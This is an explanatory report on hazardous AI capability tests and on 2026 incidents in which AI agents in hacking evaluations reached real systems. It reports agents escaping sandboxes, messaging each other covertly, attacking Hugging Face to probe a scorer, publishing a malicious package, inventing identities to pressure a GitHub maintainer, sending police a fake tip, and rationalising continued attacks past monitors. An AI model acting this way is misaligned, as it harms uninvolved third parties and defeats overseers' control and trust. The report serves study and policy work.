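# Norms and limits on hazardous AI capability demonstrations and evaluations

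## What are hazardous AI capability tests and demonstrations?

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. AI companies, governments and independent researchers run these tests, often before a model's release, to find out whether the model could break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon or do other things with serious consequences. A capability demonstration shows others that an AI system can do something, whether to inform, persuade or deter them. Most tests and demonstrations affect nobody outside them. This report uses "hazardous" for the few that can harm people who never consented to take part, or their systems. The concern became practical in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that work through many steps with little human direction) attacked a real company during one hacking test and tried to deceive real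 people during another.

### The basic terms

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it on some occasion. Tests record only performance. If a model fails to break into a test server, it may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it poor tools or a confusing task. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless, and testers use several of the riskier practices described below to get a better estimate of competence.

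The simplest hacking test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must find a hidden piece of data in a target system. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, hides an unguessable string of characters in a file or in memory. It gives the model a goal, some tools and a limited number of moves. The run succeeds if the model finds the string, so grading only requires matching text. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the British government's testing body, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), wanted more than these exercises. The usual exercise runs on a handful of Linux machines that can all reach one another. It has few false trails and rarely any defensive monitoring, and it ends when the player finds the string, whether or not a real attacker would have achieved anything by then.

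A cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or measuring attacks, is more realistic. According to *Cyber Ranges*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, a range also imitates the surrounding internet with artificial traffic, web pages and email. In AISI's ranges, a model must complete a chain of steps through simulated machines and their weaknesses, from its first foothold onward. AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, which makes them easier to attack than a well-defended network.

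In a contained evaluation, the tester intends to keep all effects inside a closed environment. An evaluation is live if the AI system can reach real networks, people or materials, even if the tester believed it could not. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise that was live by mistake, because Anthropic's models had internet access although their instructions described an offline simulation. Other evaluations are live by design. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one from July 2026, in which seven models made 122 runs on two simulated cyber ranges. The institute left the open internet available so that agents could download tools.

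The same evaluation was also an example of safeguards-off testing, which measures a model's full ability by removing the filters that block misuse in its public version. AISI can switch those filters off because it is a trusted partner of the developers. Testers can also use a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents helpful-only testing as a partial remedy for evaluations that underestimate the worst a model could do, and adds that no established method yet gives high confidence about that worst case. Safeguards-off testing need not be live, since a helpful-only model on an isolated machine cannot harm outsiders as long as the isolation holds.

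A test's scope is the set of systems and actions it authorises. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that the institute's capture-the-flag tasks require models to hack, but only within set limits, which rule out some routes to the flag. A stop condition is an event, agreed beforehand, that ends a test at once.

A live evaluation that went well illustrates both ideas. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which AI agents and ten human professionals looked for vulnerabilities in a large university's computer science networks. The scope covered 12 subnetworks with about 8,000 machines, and the university's policy ruled out destructive or excessively disruptive actions. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could end the session. A member of the university's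 IT staff monitored the network, and the team had procedures for halting the work if something went wrong. No agent went out of scope, and the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

This was penetration testing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a simulated attack by authorised experts or AI systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Authorisation separates it from the July 2026 cases but does not remove all the danger. Lin and colleagues warned that a large network scan can degrade critical services much as a deliberate attack would. A university's consent does not obviously cover every student whose email might go down.

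A demonstration can be as simple as a video. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on the subject, recommended "educational demonstrations" to keep policymakers, company leaders and the public informed about worrying capabilities. In April 2026, researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre let members of the US House of Representatives question "jailbroken" models, whose safety guardrails had been removed. In a Politico article reprinted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), the committee's chairman recalled asking one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and getting an answer in under three seconds. The session was held in private, and the presenters did not reveal the models' names.

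### Three hazards that are easy to confuse

People object to dangerous-capability testing for at least three reasons, and a rule that answers one of them may do nothing for the others.

Testing a hazardous capability can itself do harm. In 2023, while evaluating OpenAI's model GPT-4, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center used it to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, who did not know about the test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* cites this case under "harms during the course of evaluation". It also gives an extreme example, in which a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet could end with the model doing so. The paper covers these harms in a single paragraph, which advises testers to set up safety protocols "where necessary". That brief treatment was reasonable in 2023, when models could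 do much less on their own.

The results can also help attackers, even if the test touched nothing outside the laboratory. The 2023 paper explains that a published result can reveal that a new kind of attack is possible, and so encourage others to invest in it. It draws a comparison with the atomic bomb in the 1940s, whose most valuable secret was reportedly that it could work at all. It adds that test questions can become training data for someone else's model, and that the methods that draw a hidden skill out of one model may work on a similar one. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed test transcripts might expose facts about particular pathogens or weak points in a model's safeguards, and suggests redacting whatever the main findings do not need. The risk of revealing what is possible is hard to avoid in demonstrations,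 because their purpose is to show people that something can be done. Holding one in a closed room, as in the House session, limits the audience, but the people there still learn that it can be done.

The remaining worry is the capability itself, which can be dangerous whoever holds it and whether or not anyone has tested it, though how dangerous depends on the holder. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". On this view, the same model can matter little to a novice without a laboratory but a lot to a state programme that already has the equipment and staff.

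Each of these hazards can occur without the others. The House demonstration harmed nobody, yet the models it used remained, in one congressman's words, "readily off-the-shelf". A perfectly contained evaluation can still produce a transcript that no one should publish. And an agent with ordinary skills can do damage if a tester directs it at the wrong hospital. What follows is mainly about harm from the act of testing or demonstrating. It discusses publication and the capability itself only where a rule about the act would affect them.

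### Who runs the tests, and what they can touch

The same experiment can fall under different rules depending on who carries it out. AI laboratories test their own models, as in the internal evaluation in which OpenAI's models compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside evaluators such as Irregular test models on a laboratory's behalf or with its cooperation. Independent researchers, like Lin and colleagues, choose their own targets and need the target's permission. States also run tests. AISI is a government body that also serves as an outside evaluator, with privileged access to company models.

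Tests can also be sorted by what the AI system can affect, which is more useful for judging the risk to other people. Closed simulations are the safest. In U.S. Cyber Command's Cyber Flag exercise, for example, military operators hunt for intruders on fictional networks inside a simulated internet, and the organisers now use AI to help play the enemy. A tester can also risk only its own property, as AISI did when it spent two weeks using a range of models to look for faults in a staging copy of its research platform. It fixed several real ones. Tests on the open internet are riskier because they could affect anyone connected to it. AISI's July 2026 evaluation used the open internet by design, and OpenAI's reached it by accident.

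Some experiments involve living material. CSIS describes work in which researchers used AI models to draft thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 that were viable. CSIS also cites a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, which found that AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage biological task. Bengio and colleagues call a comparison between people with and without an AI model an uplift study. In both experiments, people handled the material and could have stopped at any step, whereas a hacking agent acts on its target directly and at machine speed.

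The last category is tests on an adversary's systems, where nobody expects consent. There is less evidence about these tests because states do not publish it. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarises contractor documents, first reported by The Intercept, for a programme of agents that would work on enemy networks with minimal human oversight. It is not known whether a working tool exists. Experts who spoke to The Intercept worried that such agents could pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on their way to a target. In 2025 hackers with Chinese state backing used Anthropic's model Claude in a hacking campaign. A writer for Just Security suggests that the campaign could be read as a state trying out autonomous capabilities piece by piece, which would make it both an attack and a test. Any rule about hazardous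 tests will be hard to apply to such cases, because a state that acknowledged the operation would call it espionage or self-defence.

### Limiting an act and limiting a capability

Four terms describe how states or companies might restrain these tests and demonstrations. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that has no legal force. A treaty is a legally binding agreement between states. A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity, which whoever declared it can usually revoke. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. According to Lawfare, governments are turning to non-binding arrangements as treaties and bans become politically harder to create or even maintain.

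Whatever its legal form, a limit can apply to an act or to a capability. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water limited an act. Countries that signed it could keep their bombs and continue testing them underground. The biological and chemical weapons conventions limit the capability itself. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed AI treaty, points out that they ban developing and stockpiling the weapons.

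Proposals for AI divide in the same way. A rule against running a hacking agent with safeguards off on the open internet would limit an act, and the laboratory could still keep the model and test it in a sealed range. *Article IV* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would instead limit capability by capping the computation used to train a model. Training runs below 10²² computing operations would face no oversight. Larger runs would need an international body's approval, and those above 10²⁴ would need a special exception, which the body could grant by a two-thirds vote for purposes that include safety evaluations.

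The main advantage of a limit on hazardous acts is that it requires less of the parties than a limit on capabilities, but for the same reason it does not reduce the danger of the capability itself. Forbidding a capability, rather than a quantity of computation, requires knowing which models have it. Carnegie Endowment (2024) gives examples of where such a threshold might be set, including the ability to "dramatically uplift" the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state. Only a capability evaluation can show that a model has crossed such a threshold, so a limit on capabilities requires more dangerous-capability testing, while a limit on hazardous acts would prohibit some of that testing. How much the two limits conflict depends on how much a contained evaluation can reveal.

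## What happened when AI evaluations reached real systems in 2026?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the British government's AISI disclosed that models being tested had acted against real systems or people without permission. The earliest of the main incidents happened in January, but none became public before July. Several testers discovered their incidents only by reviewing old records.

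The incidents had different causes, so a precaution that would have prevented one might not have prevented another. At OpenAI, agents broke through a boundary that should have contained them. In tests built by Irregular, a mistake left an internet connection open. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access but did not clearly tell them what they could do with it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

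In summer 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and the company ran the test with safeguards off. OpenAI intended the agents to attack only their assigned targets, without reaching the internet or contacting one another. An internal research model that the company never planned to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was on sale to the public, played a smaller part.

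The first warning signs came in May, when agents in training runs found an unauthorised way to leave messages for one another. By 26 May, some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both problems at about that time, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling security incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of an internal software service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service to communicate, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy agent activity continued for another week and knocked the service offline on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered how far the agents had got, repaired the service and reported the flaw to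 the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had an alert and a largely correct diagnosis. It seems to have lacked a stop condition, a rule requiring someone to end the test once agents were known to be outside their limits. The company's technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have" led to a faster response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary from the same day, says "should have", which fits the timeline better.

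The agents regained internet access on 8 July by exploiting a different flaw. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level control of part of the infrastructure, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. In the process, they misused an account at another company and a customer's application on the cloud service Modal.

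Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about agents inside OpenAI's research network led to a new investigation, and on 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its involvement that day, nine days after the break-in began, and made it public on 21 July.

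Two outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand. The study mainly covered 7 to 13 July, so it cannot establish what OpenAI should have understood in May.

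Many of the agents had been given unsolvable tasks. They had found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answer keys. OpenAI's summary puts more weight on the search for solutions, though it also describes agents preoccupied with the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

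Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task and joined it anyway, although a few refused. Fortune (2026) had reported earlier, in late July, that the agents did not know they were hacking, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues' account deserves more weight because it rests on about 1,300 transcripts, although the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read them and warn that the tools were often unreliable.

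OpenAI also identified failures in the test itself. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It was still improving the software after the incident, so the July version might have done worse.

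### The tests built by Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

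The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. All six were capture-the-flag exercises in environments that Irregular built. The instructions described an offline simulation, but the machines were online. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and acknowledges that either could have caught it by testing the connections beforehand or watching the runs as they happened.

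The consequences depended on the model:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with Irregular's fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and none of them stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it during the hour or so that it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. The library's own defences removed the package.
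- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from 9 September, explains that the company had used AI agents to search the records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The missed set contained an incident from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after being unable to abort its task, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The September assessment also reports that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked,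 which the July account did not mention.

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months and was discovered only because Anthropic was preparing material for an outsider. A developer's statement that it has found no further incidents is therefore only as reliable as its search. The same applies to evaluators. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update.

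Other companies' models also reached real systems from Irregular's environments. OpenAI learned from Irregular on 29 July that one of its models had attacked a real website, again because the fictional target's name matched a real domain (OpenAI, 2026). The model also found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI published an account on 4 August. By then, the affected parties knew about the incident, and Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

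Much less is public about Meta's case. The company confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a vulnerability in another organisation's service. It blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said that the model had changed the victim's internal systems. A letter to Meta from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes the target as undisclosed. It is still unclear what the model changed and when the victim found out.

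Google was the last of the four companies to disclose a case. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during another of Irregular's capture-the-flag exercises. Irregular says it notified all the relevant laboratories in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google says the model used basic techniques, thought the targets were part of the test, and stopped once it realised they were real. It also says the three companies now know about the incidents, but not when they found out. These claims come from Google, Irregular and press reports, so outsiders have little basis for judging what the model understood.

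Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario. Irregular's engineers had checked that the fictional company's name was unused but missed a little-known real domain. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and were hard to spot because legitimate hacking in a test also looks like an attack. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to finish a set of evaluations.

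A bad choice of name cannot be the whole explanation, though. Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and neither Mythos 5 nor the research model was led to its victim by a matching name. A source told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so each side made its own assumptions about how the tests would run. The more basic failure was that two organisations shared responsibility for a dangerous test and neither checked that the other had closed the connection.

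Anthropic later found problems in tests unrelated to hacking. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* summarises the company's 9 October disclosure of smaller cases in evaluations and internal use. In one, a model working on a scientific analysis ran commands on a university's server. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a made-up sighting through a tip form for an unsolved murder. A filter rejected the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, and Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on 8 October. The company judged the harm minor, but these cases suggest that a rule covering only cyber evaluations would miss some tests that can affect outsiders.

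### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's agents had open internet access by design, so they did not have to escape, and nobody had misconfigured their connection. Their task was to break into three connected parts of a simulated network and retrieve a flag. The instructions identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits. According to OpenAI, whose models were among the seven tested, the instructions did not explain how agents could and could not use the internet.

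Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

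AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and the evaluation itself had no live monitoring. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day. By then it had alerted GitHub, which helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had approached.

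AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that the outcome depended on people being careful. "No harm" here means that the attack failed. The maintainer still had to deal with a deliberate campaign of deception, and had not agreed to take part in a test.

AISI attributes what happened partly to errors in some of the instructions, which led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution. But agents also overstepped in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

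### How the causes compare

| Test | How agents reached outsiders | What they affected | Who noticed first | When affected parties heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal evaluation | Defeated boundary | Hugging Face, and accounts at other services | Hugging Face | It knew already; OpenAI admitted its role on 20 July |
| Anthropic's models, with Irregular | Mistaken connection | Three organisations, plus the third parties in the January incident | Anthropic, in later reviews | From 27 July |
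| OpenAI's model, with Irregular | Mistaken connection | One real website | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August |
| Meta's model, with Irregular | Mistaken connection | One unnamed company | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's model, with Irregular | Mistaken connection | Three companies | Irregular told the laboratories in late July | Date unclear |
| AISI's evaluation | Deliberate access, unclear scope | A GitHub project, its maintainer and other outsiders | AISI's security team | GitHub heard before 4 August |

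The categories overlap a little. Anthropic's instructions, for example, were even vaguer about scope than AISI's, since they did not say which systems Claude could attack. But the table shows that simply banning hacking agents from the open internet would have stopped only AISI's test, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular all thought they were already complying with such a rule. To catch their mistakes, a rule would also have had to require testers to check that the boundary worked and to monitor it during the test.

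Detection was poor whatever the cause. Hugging Face found the intrusion into its own systems, but the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. Of the testers, AISI detected its problem fastest, but even its alert came from a general security tool.

### Operational failure or misalignment?

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. An operational failure is a fault in how people set up and supervise a test. In an alignment failure, the model itself behaves in ways its developers did not intend, such as causing harm to complete a task. On Anthropic's first reading, Claude had been told that everything around it was simulated and acted reasonably on that false belief.

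Anthropic withdrew this reading on 9 September. It had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about their beliefs from those statements. The models had plenty of evidence that the environments were real. Anthropic concluded that they had interpreted this evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning. It also concluded that they had pursued their tasks recklessly.

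The main new evidence came from resampling experiments, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, changed the information it had, and watched whether its actions changed. This tests the first reading fairly directly, because if a false belief had caused the attack, correcting that belief should have stopped it.

Stronger hints that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a separate check, fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs one at a time, without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise the signs of a real system.

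Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions about scope might well have helped in that case.

In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop the attack as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models. When researchers later re-ran the transcript, the model continued the attack in most runs, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck.

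An investigation of the GitHub case supports the same conclusion. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* summarises the findings, which AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. Mythos 5 often continued the attack even after it repeatedly received information that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. In replays from one point in the transcript, it launched the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. A faulty setup alone cannot explain such a gap between models in similar conditions. However, the replays began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack someone in a fresh test. AISI also saw other models carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, so the problem is not confined to Mythos 5.

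The operational explanation still has considerable merit, because conditions that testers control clearly make a large difference. Anthropic maintains that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline, as it intended. Irregular argues that its main incident does not show that any particular model is remarkable, since the real site was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. This is persuasive about the models' skill, but it does not explain why some of them continued after recognising that the target was real. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could cut its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

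The open connection explains how Claude could reach outsiders, and misalignment helps explain what it did after reaching them. At OpenAI, reaching outsiders also involved misalignment, because the agents broke the boundary themselves. Newer models may behave better, but the evidence is mixed. In a simulated version of the software-library incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real systems because the models said, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

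Most of this evidence comes from the companies and the institute that ran the tests, so an independent view would help. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its case too. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on either.

Anthropic tested several safeguards on the transcripts of its first three incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it, too, accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

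## Why run tests or demonstrations that could do harm?

The hacking evaluations that went wrong in 2026 were all meant to measure what a model could do. Evaluators want these tests to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet and try to get around a developer's filters. Researchers and companies also sometimes take such risks to produce a vivid example that will persuade officials or the public, and states take them to convince rivals that they have capabilities they normally keep secret.

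### Persuading officials and the public

A real event can convince people whom a simulation would not. When AISI disclosed its incident, it said it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It added that this kind of deception had been largely theoretical until recently. Because of the incident, AISI staff must now justify giving an agent internet access.

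But AISI's case was convincing partly because nobody had staged it. A company that sells a model benefits when people think the model is powerful, so an audience has reason to distrust its demonstrations. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the 2026 incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. Constellation Research asked in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether the disclosure was a real worry or marketing.

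The theory that the incidents were stunts fits the record badly, because the developers were slow to discover some of them and Google confirmed its own only after a newspaper reported it. Still, anyone who attacked a real target to make a point would face the same suspicion with better reason. The demonstrator would choose the model, the instructions and the target, so the attack would show that the system can do such a thing when someone arranges it, but not that it does so unprompted, which is what made AISI's case striking.

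There are also harmless ways to persuade people that a model is dangerous. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for public release. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, about 50 industry partners received access to strengthen their defences. AISI found that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. Outsiders could therefore check Anthropic's claim without anyone attacking an organisation that hadn't agreed to it. If some officials may believe only a real break-in, one at an organisation that had volunteered should convince them just as well.

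### Making a rival believe

States have a more serious reason for demonstrations, which is to deter adversaries from acting by threatening a response. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling to explain that the adversary must understand the threat, believe it, and expect to escape punishment if it complies. A state cannot meet any of these requirements with a capability that the adversary has never heard of.

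In June 1945, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, proposed a less harmful way to demonstrate the weapon. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) urged the government not to bomb Japan without warning, and suggested first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations "on the desert or a barren island".

The Franck Report argued for a demonstration of the atomic bomb mainly because of what would happen after the war. Scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics, so secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. After that, its safety would depend on an international agreement, which would require trust. Other countries would be unlikely to trust a government that had built the bomb in secret, used it suddenly and then proposed to abolish it. A demonstration would also leave open the option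 of using the bomb against Japan later, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

Franck and colleagues also gave an argument against their own proposal. If no agreement followed, an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". Anyone who thought an agreement unlikely should therefore want to delay even a harmless demonstration. The United States could expect a substantial stockpile in five or six years, and if it waited until then, its rivals would have to invest without knowing that the bomb worked. The committee also saw drawbacks to waiting. The public might not fund a weapon it had never seen, information might leak anyway, and the secrecy would make other nations suspicious.

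The government's scientific advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, rejected the proposal. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they concluded that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender. They judged the demonstration as a way to end the war, while Franck's committee was mostly concerned with the negotiations afterwards. A state demonstrating an AI capability would face a similar difficulty, because a demonstration mild enough to build trust may not frighten anyone.

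Demonstrating a cyber capability can also make it useless, whereas a bomb still works after a rival has watched one explode. A hacking technique usually depends on a weakness in the target's systems, and a target that knows about the weakness can repair it or disconnect the machine. For this reason, Libicki (2013), in *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, described such capabilities as hard to demonstrate, even though deterrence requires others to have a good idea of them.

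In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) found the same problem with other secret weapons. A state that keeps a capability secret deters nobody. If it claims to have the capability without proving it, adversaries may not believe it, but proof may help them develop a countermeasure. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability.

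Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that revealing a secret capability can still make sense when its owner could duplicate it and the adversary may struggle to counter it. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying. The interception method was not unique, and changing the Soviet communications system would have been slow and expensive. A state can also reveal an effect while hiding how it works, as the United States seems to have done with stealth aircraft in the 1980s.

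Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, proposed a way to do this with hacking. A state privately tells its rival about one previously unknown flaw in the rival's systems, without exploiting it. The rival can then repair the flaw, and it learns something about the quality of the sender's remaining arsenal. It also sees that the sender was willing to give up something valuable, and the seriousness of the flaw indicates how much the sender cares about the dispute. The repair might disable other tools that relied on the same route, and the rival might misunderstand the message. But the method harms nobody, and the rival can back down without public embarrassment.

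AI may make this approach easier, because revealing a few flaws need not weaken the capability that found them. A target can repair every flaw it hears about and still not know what a capable model will find next. But if a model can find flaws easily, giving one up is weaker evidence of the sender's resolve.

A live attack on a bystander would add little. The victim might not notice the intrusion, and if it did, it could not easily tell whether an AI system or a skilled team was responsible. The attacker would have to release records to prove that it was an AI system, and records from a sealed range could show much the same skill. Lonergan considers AI capabilities especially hard to signal because the systems are opaque and their owners want to keep them secret. Libicki (2018) doubts that even a successful signal would matter much. In one of his examples, a cyberattack would disable air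 defences so that an air raid could get through. The aggressor would mainly fear the raid, and the cyber capability would be "a second- or third-order consideration".

### Deterrence when rivals cannot see each other's progress

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence over AI development itself, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals might begin with espionage and covert tampering, and in dire circumstances threaten or attack other assets. This deterrence works only if each side knows roughly how far the other has progressed.

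AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they would know:

- Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but progress may come from better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its US competitors.
- A breakthrough could come too quickly for intelligence agencies to detect it and for leaders to respond.
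- Many laboratories, some with several sites, do the work, which makes it hard to watch them all.
- Spying that can track a rival's progress can also steal it, so the spying could itself cause an escalation.

Overestimating or underestimating a threat could be disastrous. A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance, and attack. Or it might miss an important new model design and respond too late.

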